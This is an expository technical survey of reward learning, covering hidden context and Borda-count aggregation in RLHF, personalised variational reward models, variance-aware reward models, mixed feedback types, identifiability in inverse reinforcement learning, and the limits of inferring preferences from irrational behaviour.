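In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Training the chatbot on a reward fitted to users' choices makes it mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms low-income students a great deal. The hidden context here is the rater's income, but it could also be the instructions a rater followed, the day of the week, or a random lapse of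 attention.

### A vote by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the standard fit ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the 51% rank the answers A, B, C, while the 49% rank them B, C, A.

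| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

B now gets the highest reward, although most people still prefer A to B. The order of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the designer included and how often each pair appears. A data set that compared A with B far more often than either with C could rank A above B again.

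Raters can exploit this. If the 51% falsely report that C is better than B, B's average drops to 49% and A wins.

The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like noise, adding an independent random amount from the same distribution to each answer's benefit. The condition fails when a minority has a large stake in one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method using comparisons alone can recover the average-benefit ranking in every case.

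Raters' mistakes can help a little. If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise, the 51% who prefer A pick it only 73% of the time because they care so little, while the 49% who prefer B almost always pick B. B then wins 63% of the comparisons. But this only works if mistakes follow the formula, and even then the help is limited because people can't choose B more than 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. If the group that prefers B by 10 points were 30% of the population, A would win 51% of the comparisons even though its average benefit would be 0.7 and B's would be 3.0.

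### Giving each rater a code

One remedy is to let the reward differ between raters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives each rater an unobserved *code* $z$, a short list of numbers representing their tastes. A network called the *encoder* takes a few of the rater's comparisons and outputs a bell-shaped distribution over codes, $q(z \mid D_h)$, where $D_h$ is the set of comparisons from rater $h$. The reward predictor takes the code as an extra input, $f(x,a,z)$. The only extra data the method needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

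Training the two networks directly would mean averaging the probability of each rater's choices over every possible code, which is too expensive. Poddar and colleagues instead maximise an *evidence lower bound*. For one rater, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\Bigl[\sum_{(x,a^+,a^-) \in D_h} \ln \sigma\bigl(f(x,a^+,z) - f(x,a^-,z)\bigr)\Bigr] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr).$$

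The first term is high when codes drawn from the encoder explain the rater's choices. The second penalizes information in the code by measuring how far the encoder's distribution for this rater lies from the *prior* $p(z)$, a standard bell curve that is the same for every rater. With $\beta = 1$, the whole expression never exceeds the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choices, so raising it raises a guaranteed minimum for that probability.

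A code is worth having only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than the penalty for using it. Suppose the raters in the earlier example, half of whom like short answers and half long ones, always choose by length. Without a code, the best prediction for each choice is 50%, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 = 0.69$ per comparison. A code that names the rater's type removes this loss but adds a penalty of 0.69 once per rater, so it lowers the total from the second comparison onwards. If raters follow their type only 60% of the time, naming the type reduces the loss by just 0.02 per comparison, and it takes 35 comparisons to outweigh the penalty.

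At test time, a new user answers a few questions and the encoder infers a code from the answers, with no retraining. The implementation in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) draws codes at random from a distribution during training but uses the centre of the distribution for evaluation, so the same user always gets the same scores.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated chatbot users, some of whom cared only about helpfulness and some only about honesty. With GPT-2 as the language model, the method predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, against 49.8% for a single reward. With four types of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so with two types a single reward could hardly do better than chance. The encoder can tell the types apart, but its benefit would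 be smaller on ordinary data, where people agree about many pairs.

The scale of the fitted rewards also varied widely between codes, which made it hard to train one policy for all users. The researchers therefore replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the item to a randomly chosen alternative. This is a Borda count for one person, and averaging it over all raters gives the population's Borda count again. The codes can therefore help a chatbot give each person the answer they prefer, but they don't solve the problem in the opening example if everyone has to receive the same answer.

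### When the code is ignored or stores noise

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the reward predictor often learns to ignore the code, a failure known as *posterior collapse*. The model then predicts the same rewards for everybody. They tested this on a simple data set about favourite pets and on chatbot data with two or four types of simulated user.

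| Data | Language model | Single reward | Variational preference learning | Kim and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets | Llama, 8 billion | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two user types | Llama, 8 billion | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four user types | Llama, 8 billion | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The single reward scored 62.6%, which suggests that the two-type data still included many pairs on which the types agree. That would explain why the large gain from 2024 disappeared.

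Kim and Kim blame the code's collapse on noisy feedback, which makes the code unreliable early in training, and on a predictor strong enough to fit the data from the prompt and answer alone. They tried values of $\beta$ between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $3 \times 10^{-5}$, so small that the objective is no longer a true lower bound. The information penalty can't be the whole explanation, because on the two-type data the code collapsed completely at the smallest value with both language models, but not at a value ten times larger.

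A practitioner can detect collapse in four ways:

- Reverse every choice in a rater's comparisons and run the encoder again. A working encoder should move the centre of its distribution to roughly the opposite point. A collapsed one gives the same output as before.
- Count the *active units*, the dimensions of the code whose average value varies between raters. In a fully collapsed model there are none.
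- Compare the encoder's distribution with the prior. After collapse, the two are nearly identical for every rater.
- Replace the inferred code with a random draw from the prior. If the predictions are just as good, the code isn't contributing anything.

A code can have many active units without helping to predict raters' choices. In the third row of the table, 91% of the code's dimensions were active under variational preference learning, so the code varied from rater to rater, but accuracy was only 0.1 points above that of the single reward.

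A rater's code can store noise, because the encoder sees the same choices that the predictor has to explain. If the penalty on the information in the code is weak, the encoder can record the rater's mistakes as preferences. Accuracy then rises on the comparisons used to infer the code but not on the same rater's other comparisons. Inferring the code from one set of comparisons and scoring it on another is therefore safer. Another useful check is to give each rater somebody else's code, which should lower accuracy if the codes capture real differences between raters.

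Kim and Kim built the reversal test into training. Their method adds a loss that takes a rater and an imaginary rater who makes the opposite choices, and pushes their codes towards opposite points. It also changes how the networks produce and use the code. The method avoided complete collapse in every setting they tried and added less than 2% to the computing time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) limits what a code can express by making each user's reward a weighted average of a few learned reward functions that all users share. For a user with only three comparisons, the model can then use what it has learned from everyone else. The model also makes less confident predictions when the shared rewards disagree. If two equally weighted rewards favour an answer by 3 and by −1, the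 average gap of 1 would normally imply a 73% chance that the user prefers that answer, but the method predicts 65%.

They compared it with earlier methods, including two personalised ones from 2025, PAL and LoRe. PersonalLLM has simulated users, while TL;DR contains real people's judgements of summaries and PRISM contains real people's judgements of chatbot conversations.

| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | PRISM |
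|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.4% | 60.9% | 60.1% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.6% | 57.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 89.0% | 61.2% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 89.0% | 61.7% | 60.0% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |

Variational preference learning did worse than a single reward on all three. Even the best method gained only about two points of accuracy on data from real people. Its probabilities improved more than its accuracy did. On PRISM, the average difference between predicted and actual preference rates fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. For a designer with a handful of comparisons per user, a single reward is a strong baseline for judging any personalised model.

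### Learning a mean and a spread

If the designer doesn't know which rater made which comparison, the model can't infer individual codes. It can still estimate how much an answer's reward varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, so that

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula treats the rewards of the two answers as independent, although the same person judges both.

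They trained the model on chatbot data in which half the comparisons favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one, without labels showing which was which. The answers explained 53% of the variation in reward, compared with 89% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 77% for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. A low percentage can therefore indicate that a data set mixes objectives, although careless rating lowers it too, and the designer needs a comparable single-objective data set to know what counts as low.

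The spread can also make a policy more cautious. A single reward fitted to the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring answers by the bottom 1% of their estimated reward cut this to 20%. A variant that assigns probabilities to a list of possible reward values cut it to 13%. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by about two points in both cases.

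However, comparisons don't fully determine the mean and the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the scale is unknown as well as the usual constant, because multiplying every mean and every spread by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged. For example, a 76% preference fits means of 1 and 0 with spreads of 1, but also means of 10 and 0 with spreads of 10.

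Like the constant, this multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt when raters compare only answers to the same prompt. A larger spread for one prompt than for another therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about the first.

Fang and colleagues fix this with two *anchor* labels for single answers, which record whether the answer's reward exceeds a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of clearing each threshold, then

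$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad \mu = t_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1).$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and half the raters put each of two answers above 1, so that threshold alone can't distinguish them. If 84% of raters put the first answer above −1, its mean is 1 and its spread is 2. If 98% put the second above −1, its mean is also 1, but its spread is only 1.

They trained models on data with several raters per comparison and measured accuracy on RewardBench. The anchor labels came from either Skywork, an existing reward model, or the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

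| Training data | Single reward | Mean and spread, no anchors | Anchors from Skywork | Anchors from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |

Learning a spread made little difference without anchors, but the models clearly improved when anchors were added. However, the anchors also gave these models another model's assessment of each answer, which the models without anchors never received. A single reward trained with the same anchor labels would be a fairer baseline. The improvement was also uneven. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, the single reward trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, while the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors scored 58.2%.

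The labels don't quite match the theory either. The formula needs the share of people who would put an answer above each threshold, but the experiments thresholded one score per answer. Each answer's label is therefore always yes or always no, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ are 0 or 1 and the formula gives no finite spread. The spread the network learns may partly reflect how hard the other model's scores are to predict. Someone who wants to measure human disagreement should collect the anchor labels from several people.

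### Combining different kinds of feedback

People can also express the same preference in different ways, for example by rating a robot's behaviour, stopping it or showing it what to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating these as *reward-rational choices*, using the earlier formula $P(c) \propto e^{\beta r(c)}$. For an emergency stop, the options are the moments when the person could have pressed the button, and each stands for the robot's behaviour up to that moment.

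Pieces of feedback are assumed to be independent given the reward, so their probabilities multiply. The reliability $\beta$ determines how much each piece counts. If one candidate reward scores clip 1 one point above clip 2 and another scores it one point below, a single choice of clip 1 multiplies the odds of the first candidate over the second by $e^{\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 if $\beta = 1$ and 148 if $\beta = 5$.

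*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated robot and driving tasks. The researchers generated about 10,000 examples of each type: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. The two types that describe groups of situations generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations were best for a swimming robot. Both group types were also less affected by added noise. However, the group scores were averages of the true reward, and people would struggle to give such precise scores.

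The learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained policy would perform. A humanoid robot reached nearly expert performance with a weakly correlated reward, while a four-legged robot did poorly with a strongly correlated reward.

Averaging the six learned rewards matched the best single feedback type for one running robot but did no better than the average type for a walking one. Separately trained rewards can differ in scale, so a plain average gives the most influence to whichever has the largest values.

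Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, instead fit one reward to all the feedback at once. The hidden quantity in their evidence lower bound is the reward itself, and each type of feedback has its own likelihood:

- For a comparison, it is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the total rewards of the two clips.
- For a demonstration, the probability of each action increases with the total reward that the best behaviour could collect after it.
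- A rating depends on where the clip's total reward, plus noise, falls between a series of cutpoints. With cutpoints at −1 and 1, a clip worth 0 gets the middle rating 46% of the time.
- The probability of a stop increases with the mistakes the robot has made so far, with recent ones counting more.

An additional network estimates long-term values, and a term in the objective keeps these estimates consistent with the reward. The learner therefore does not have to solve the whole task again each time the reward changes.

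All the feedback was simulated. In the main experiment, each type came with its own fixed amount of data, so combining types also added data. A second experiment gave every combination the same total number of examples. In the table, 100 is roughly the performance of a policy trained on the true reward and 0 is random behaviour.

| Task | Best single type, fixed amounts | All four, fixed amounts | Best single type, equal totals | Best pair, equal totals | All four, equal totals |
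|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| Lunar lander | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

When the total amount of feedback was held equal, using all four types was no better than using the best single type on any of these tasks, and it was clearly worse on two of the grids. Demonstrations plus ratings did best on the cliff and sparse grids. A designer who can collect only a limited amount of feedback should therefore concentrate on one or two informative types. The equal-total results may also be optimistic, because Baur and colleagues chose the training settings and the split between types by checking performance under the true reward, which nobody has in a real application.

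Fitting the types jointly worked better than averaging separate rewards. With the fixed amounts, the joint fit scored 100 on the cliff grid and 95 on the trap grid, while averaging scored 55 and 47.

In Baur and colleagues' method, the assumed reliability of each feedback type determines its weight. Setting the reliabilities therefore still means deciding how much each type counts, although they present the method as removing that decision. To test the effect of a wrong assumption, they generated very noisy feedback of one type while the model still treated it as reliable. On the cliff and sparse grids, the joint fit kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier than assumed. When the single demonstration was noisier than assumed, the fit kept only 38% on the cliff grid and 50% on the sparse grid.

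## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

The demonstrator's assumed reliability determines how much weight demonstrations get relative to other feedback. When demonstrations are the only data, this assumption also sets the scale of the reward.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) looks for a reward that makes observed behaviour likely. Suppose a commuter takes the coast road on 75% of mornings and the motorway on the rest. If the commuter picks each road with probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where $r$ is the road's reward and the *temperature* $\alpha$ is the inverse of the reliability $\beta$ in the earlier formula, then the coast road's reward is higher by $\alpha \ln 3$. This gap is 1.10 at temperature 1 and 2.20 at temperature 2. As with comparisons, the data determine only the ratio of the gap to the temperature.

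### Making the observed behaviour likely

In most demonstrations, an action also affects which choices come next. The *maximum-entropy* model, which goes back to work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, assumes that people take this into account but still choose with some randomness. In state $s$, a person takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

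$V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in $s$ plus the value of the next state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each later step.

To fit the reward, the learner can write it as a weighted sum of features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top \phi(s,a)$. For the commuter, the features might be traffic lights passed and minutes of sea view. At temperature 1, the log-likelihood $\ell$ of the demonstrations has the gradient

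$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrated}}\Bigl[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\Bigl[\sum_t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Bigr],$$

as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) sets out. If the real commuter passes two traffic lights on an average trip and the model's commuter passes five, the weight on traffic lights goes down. Training stops when the averages match.

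This objective is also contrastive, and it uses the model's own behaviour as the rejected data. Unlike learning from comparisons, it doesn't require people to supply bad examples. However, the learner has to compute a new policy every time the weights change.

The formula is exactly the gradient of the likelihood only if actions have predictable results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that matching the averages and maximising the likelihood are equivalent with unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample when chance affects what happens next. For example, a commuter who was lucky with the lights looks, in the averages, like one who avoids them. However, matching the averages is a convex problem when the reward is linear in the features, so a search can't get stuck at a poor solution, while maximising the likelihood is not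 convex in general.

The approach works at large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a route-preference model for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which Barnes and colleagues fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of IRL.

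### The same model in economics

Economists derived these formulas differently. In *dynamic discrete choice*, which John Rust developed in 1987 from earlier work on one-off choices, people always take their best option, but part of the reward is hidden from the researcher and varies from one occasion to the next, such as having a friend to visit on the coast. If the hidden parts follow the Gumbel distribution, the choices look random to an outsider and have exactly the probabilities given above. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the two models produce the same distribution of behaviour when their scales match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

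The difference still matters to anyone who acts on the result. We can set the motorway's reward to 0 and the coast road's to 1.10. If the commuter's motorway mornings are mistakes, the commuter's average reward is $0.75 \times 1.10 = 0.82$, and a car that always took the coast road would raise it to 1.10. If the commuter has private reasons for taking the motorway, the average reward including those reasons is $\ln(1 + 3) = 1.39$, and the same car would lower it to 1.10.

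Economists estimate rewards mainly to predict what people will do when the rules change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, whose tax on new cars has long been among the world's highest. The tax has varied little in past data, so a model that only copied past behaviour couldn't predict the effect of a cut. In 2022, Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated people's preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

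### What behaviour leaves open

Predictions of this kind need the right reward, and behaviour in one environment doesn't determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what remains unknown. They assume that the learner knows the policy $\pi$, the effects of every action, the discount factor and the temperature. One can then choose any value $v(s)$ for each state, and exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

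$$r(s,a) = \alpha \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries, but the policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent entries because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves $n$ unknowns, one for each state.

Any two rewards that fit therefore differ by *potential shaping*. For some function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential,

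$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s).$$

Take a cat that can be in the kitchen or the garden and can stay or move at each step. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose the cat gets a reward of 1 for every step that it begins in the garden. Now add shaping with a potential of 0 for the kitchen and 10 for the garden.

| Action | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
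| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ | 0 |
| Go out | 0 | $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ | 9 |
| Stay in the garden | 1 | $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ | 0 |
| Come in | 1 | $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ | −9 |

The original cat enjoys the garden, while the shaped cat doesn't care where it is but loves going out and hates coming in. At temperature 1, both choose the garden 71% of the time from either room. Shaping lowers the total reward of every plan that starts in the garden by 10 and leaves plans that start in the kitchen unchanged, so it never affects which plan is better from a given room.

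The two rewards predict different behavior if somebody locks the door while the cat is in the kitchen. Pushing the door no longer gets the cat out, so under the original reward, the cat pushes it half the time and sits still the other half. The shaped reward still gives 9 for trying to go out, so it predicts that the cat will push the locked door 99.99% of the time.

The trouble comes from storing 9 as the reward of the action, because 9 is correct only if the door opens. This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 proof that potential shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, because their shaping term depends on where the cat ends up and would be 0 at a locked door.

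### What removes the ambiguity

One remedy is to know the reward of a reference action in every state. In econometrics, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) gave the classical identification result, and Kang presents their reference action as an "anchor". The formula from Cao and colleagues shows why it works. If $a_0$ is the anchor, the only unknowns left in

$$v(s) = r(s,a_0) - \alpha \ln \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid a_0]$$

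are the state values. There is one equation for each of them, and the discount factor guarantees a single solution. Knowing the rewards of a whole policy, with one known reward for each state, would supply the same number of equations.

Suppose the cat's observer knows that staying put is worth 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the garden. Solving the equations gives values of 12.4 and 13.4 and recovers the original reward. If the observer instead makes the natural assumption that staying put is worth 0 everywhere, the equations return the shaped reward, which gives 9 for going out. The shaped reward fits the cat's behaviour perfectly, so the observer would not notice the error until the door was locked.

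Watching the cat in a second environment removes the need for an anchor. When the door is locked, both actions lead to the same place, so an even split means their immediate rewards are equal. When the door is open, the cat goes out 71% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.9 in $Q$. This gap must come from future value, so being in the garden is worth $0.9/0.9 = 1$ more than being in the kitchen. Putting this difference into the formula gives all four rewards up to a common constant.

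Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general if they differ sufficiently. Two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough. A door that only jammed occasionally would be a poor second environment because the cat would make almost the same choices in both, so small errors in measuring those choices would cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to any number of demonstrators and to cases where the effects of actions are known only approximately. It also shows that choices can't reveal rewards that depend only on variables nobody can influence, such as an extra reward the cat gets on sunny days whatever it does.

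A deadline can help in the same way if the reward stays constant over time. On its last step, the cat has no future to consider, so its choices reveal the differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, they also reflect where the cat wants to spend the last step. For tasks with predictable results in which the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within $d$ steps, Cao and colleagues show that $d + 1$ steps are enough, so the cat needs only two. The observer must also know what the final position itself is worth.

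If the reward changes over time, the problem has far more unknowns. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, reduce them by looking for the explanation with the fewest reward changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task, finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, and then repeats the search on the steps before it. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes in polynomial time. They also treat rewards that combine a few unknown features. This requires finding a low-rank matrix, a problem they solve approximately. Both methods choose the simplest reward that fits. That reward is the person's own only if the person's reward is equally simple and no other reward ties with it.

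A learner can also choose one reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, and proves how accurately the chosen reward can be estimated from a finite sample. The guarantee applies only to the chosen reward, which may be as wrong about locked doors as the shaped reward.

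All these remedies leave a constant added to the reward undetermined unless the anchor fixes it. The constant is harmless for the cat, whose task never ends, but it can cause problems when behaviour affects how long a task lasts. The robot, for example, never docked because it earned a point for each step it waited.

### How many demonstrations it takes

When the features leave no ambiguity about the reward, the error shrinks quickly as demonstrations are added. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the difference between the fitted model's behaviour and the demonstrator's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole trajectories. Earlier bounds on the excess loss of IRL fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the number of demonstrations $n$. Theirs falls as $1/n$, so reducing the error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred. If actions have predictable results and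 the model is correct, classical theory puts the average divergence at about $d/(2n)$ for $d$ features and large $n$. With ten features and 500 demonstrations, this is 0.01.

The squared error in the feature weights also falls as $1/n$, which has been proven to be the best possible rate in this setting, apart from logarithmic factors. When actions have random results, it is still unknown whether any method is both as accurate as possible and fast enough to compute.

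The upper bounds hold even if no reward in the chosen class explains the demonstrator's behaviour. In that case, the learned reward approaches the one in the class whose predicted behaviour is closest to what the person did. That reward may be far from what the person wanted. The work is purely theoretical, so experiments have yet to show how many demonstrations practical systems need.

### Rewards inside diffusion policies

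Robots often learn from demonstrations by copying, without a reward. A *diffusion policy* produces a movement by starting from random numbers and removing noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the direction in which actions become more probable, which is the gradient of $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, point out that under the maximum-entropy model

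$$\nabla_a \ln \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

because $V(s)$ doesn't change with the action. The copying network has therefore already learned the slope of $Q$.

EnergyFlow trains a network to give each action a single score and uses the slope of that score to remove noise. A network that outputs directions without a score can imply that action A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

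Adding up the slopes gives $Q$ only up to an unknown constant for each state, so the scores rank actions correctly within a state but can't be used to compare actions in different states. These constants are the unknown state values from the cat example, and using a better network wouldn't recover them.

The researchers tested how well the method copies demonstrations on five simulated manipulation tasks from each of two collections.

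| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Diffusion policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IQ-Learn, an earlier IRL method | 69.8% | 68.9% |

The largest gain over the diffusion policy on RoboMimic was on the hardest task, hanging up a tool, where the success rate rose from 77.2% to 84.2%. These results show that requiring a consistent score doesn't hurt imitation, but they don't test the recovered reward.

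Ji and colleagues trained new policies on two of the tasks with the learned score as the reward. Training on the raw score stalled early. Subtracting the average score of 16 random actions in the same state fixed this, and the policies did almost as well as those trained on a detailed hand-written reward. Adding a reward for finishing the task worked best. The researchers attribute the improvement to the adjusted reward depending on transitions between states, but their formula contains only the current state and action. More likely, the subtraction removed arbitrary bonuses for being in particular states. It replaces these unknown constants with a convention that is not guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour in every task.

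### Assuming a simple reward instead of a simple demonstrator

A learner can sometimes act well without identifying the correct reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions with many correct answers, such as a maths problem with millions of valid write-ups. Training usually maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, which works if the demonstrator's way of choosing answers comes from a small set of possibilities. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a small set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards. This assumption is weaker when the demonstrator is always correct, because a single rule allows any number of ways to choose among the correct answers.

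Maximum likelihood can fail under the weaker assumption. Suppose the true rule accepts 11 answers to a question and a rival rule accepts 10, with one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives the common one. A learner that assumes the demonstrator picks evenly among the accepted answers gives each demonstration a probability of 1/11 under the true rule and 1/10 under the rival. It therefore chooses the rival, however many demonstrations it sees. If it then picks evenly among the rival's 10 answers, it is right one time in ten.

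Their alternative gives every candidate rule a weight, starting at 1. For each new question, the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer with the greatest total weight among the rules that accept it.
2. It sees a demonstrated answer, but isn't told whether its own was right.
3. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstrated answer.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

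The total weight never grows. The learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrated one, so the learner discards at least as much weight as it adds. Every mistake doubles the true rule's weight, and that weight can't exceed the starting total of $|\mathcal{R}|$, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, or 10 with 1,024 candidates. A plain majority vote among the rules that fit can make more than 500 mistakes.

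A general version allows imperfect demonstrators and rewards between 0 and 1, and guarantees performance almost as good as the demonstrator's. The guarantee is still loose for large models. A reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters has up to $2^{32\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so the bound allows 32 billion mistakes, and no computer could store a weight for each setting.

### When people plan badly

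To do better than its demonstrators, a system has to distinguish their goals from their errors. The maximum-entropy model treats errors as noise and assumes that people make an error less often the more reward it loses them. But many human errors are systematic. If someone wants to stop smoking but smokes on 75% of occasions, the model assigns smoking a reward 1.10 higher than abstaining. More observations of the same behavior make this estimate more precise but don't correct it.

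False beliefs and missing information cause similar errors. If a driver avoids a bridge because they mistakenly believe it is closed, the learned reward will penalize bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can include the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation alone can't solve the problem. They call the process that turns a person's reward into behaviour a *planner*. It includes all the person's biases, and the learner sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward produce together. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into that behaviour. Among the pairs that fit are:

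- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward of −1 for whatever the person does;
- a planner that ignores the reward and produces this behaviour regardless, and a reward of zero everywhere.

The same behavior could also come from a person who is good at maximizing one reward or equally good at minimizing its opposite. In the commuter example, a temperature of −1 and a gap of −1.10 give the same 75%. This is the sign ambiguity again, and observing the person in a second environment doesn't resolve it, because someone who consistently minimizes a reward would do so there too.

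A learner that acts on its guess of the reward risks high regret. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward that fits the demonstrated behaviour would give that policy at least half the greatest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual response to such results, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into one of the three odd pairs above, so these pairs are close to the simplest possible. A reasonable description of a person would be longer, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be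 stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of the planner would have to include the strength of the effect for each good.

The researchers acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the reasonable pair would be the shortest. They exclude such languages by requiring that converting any pair into one of the odd pairs lengthen the program by at most a fixed amount, but they leave that amount to intuition. Their claim that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the odd ones is a conjecture. The mirror-image result is better supported, since reversing both the planner and the reward takes very little code in any ordinary language.

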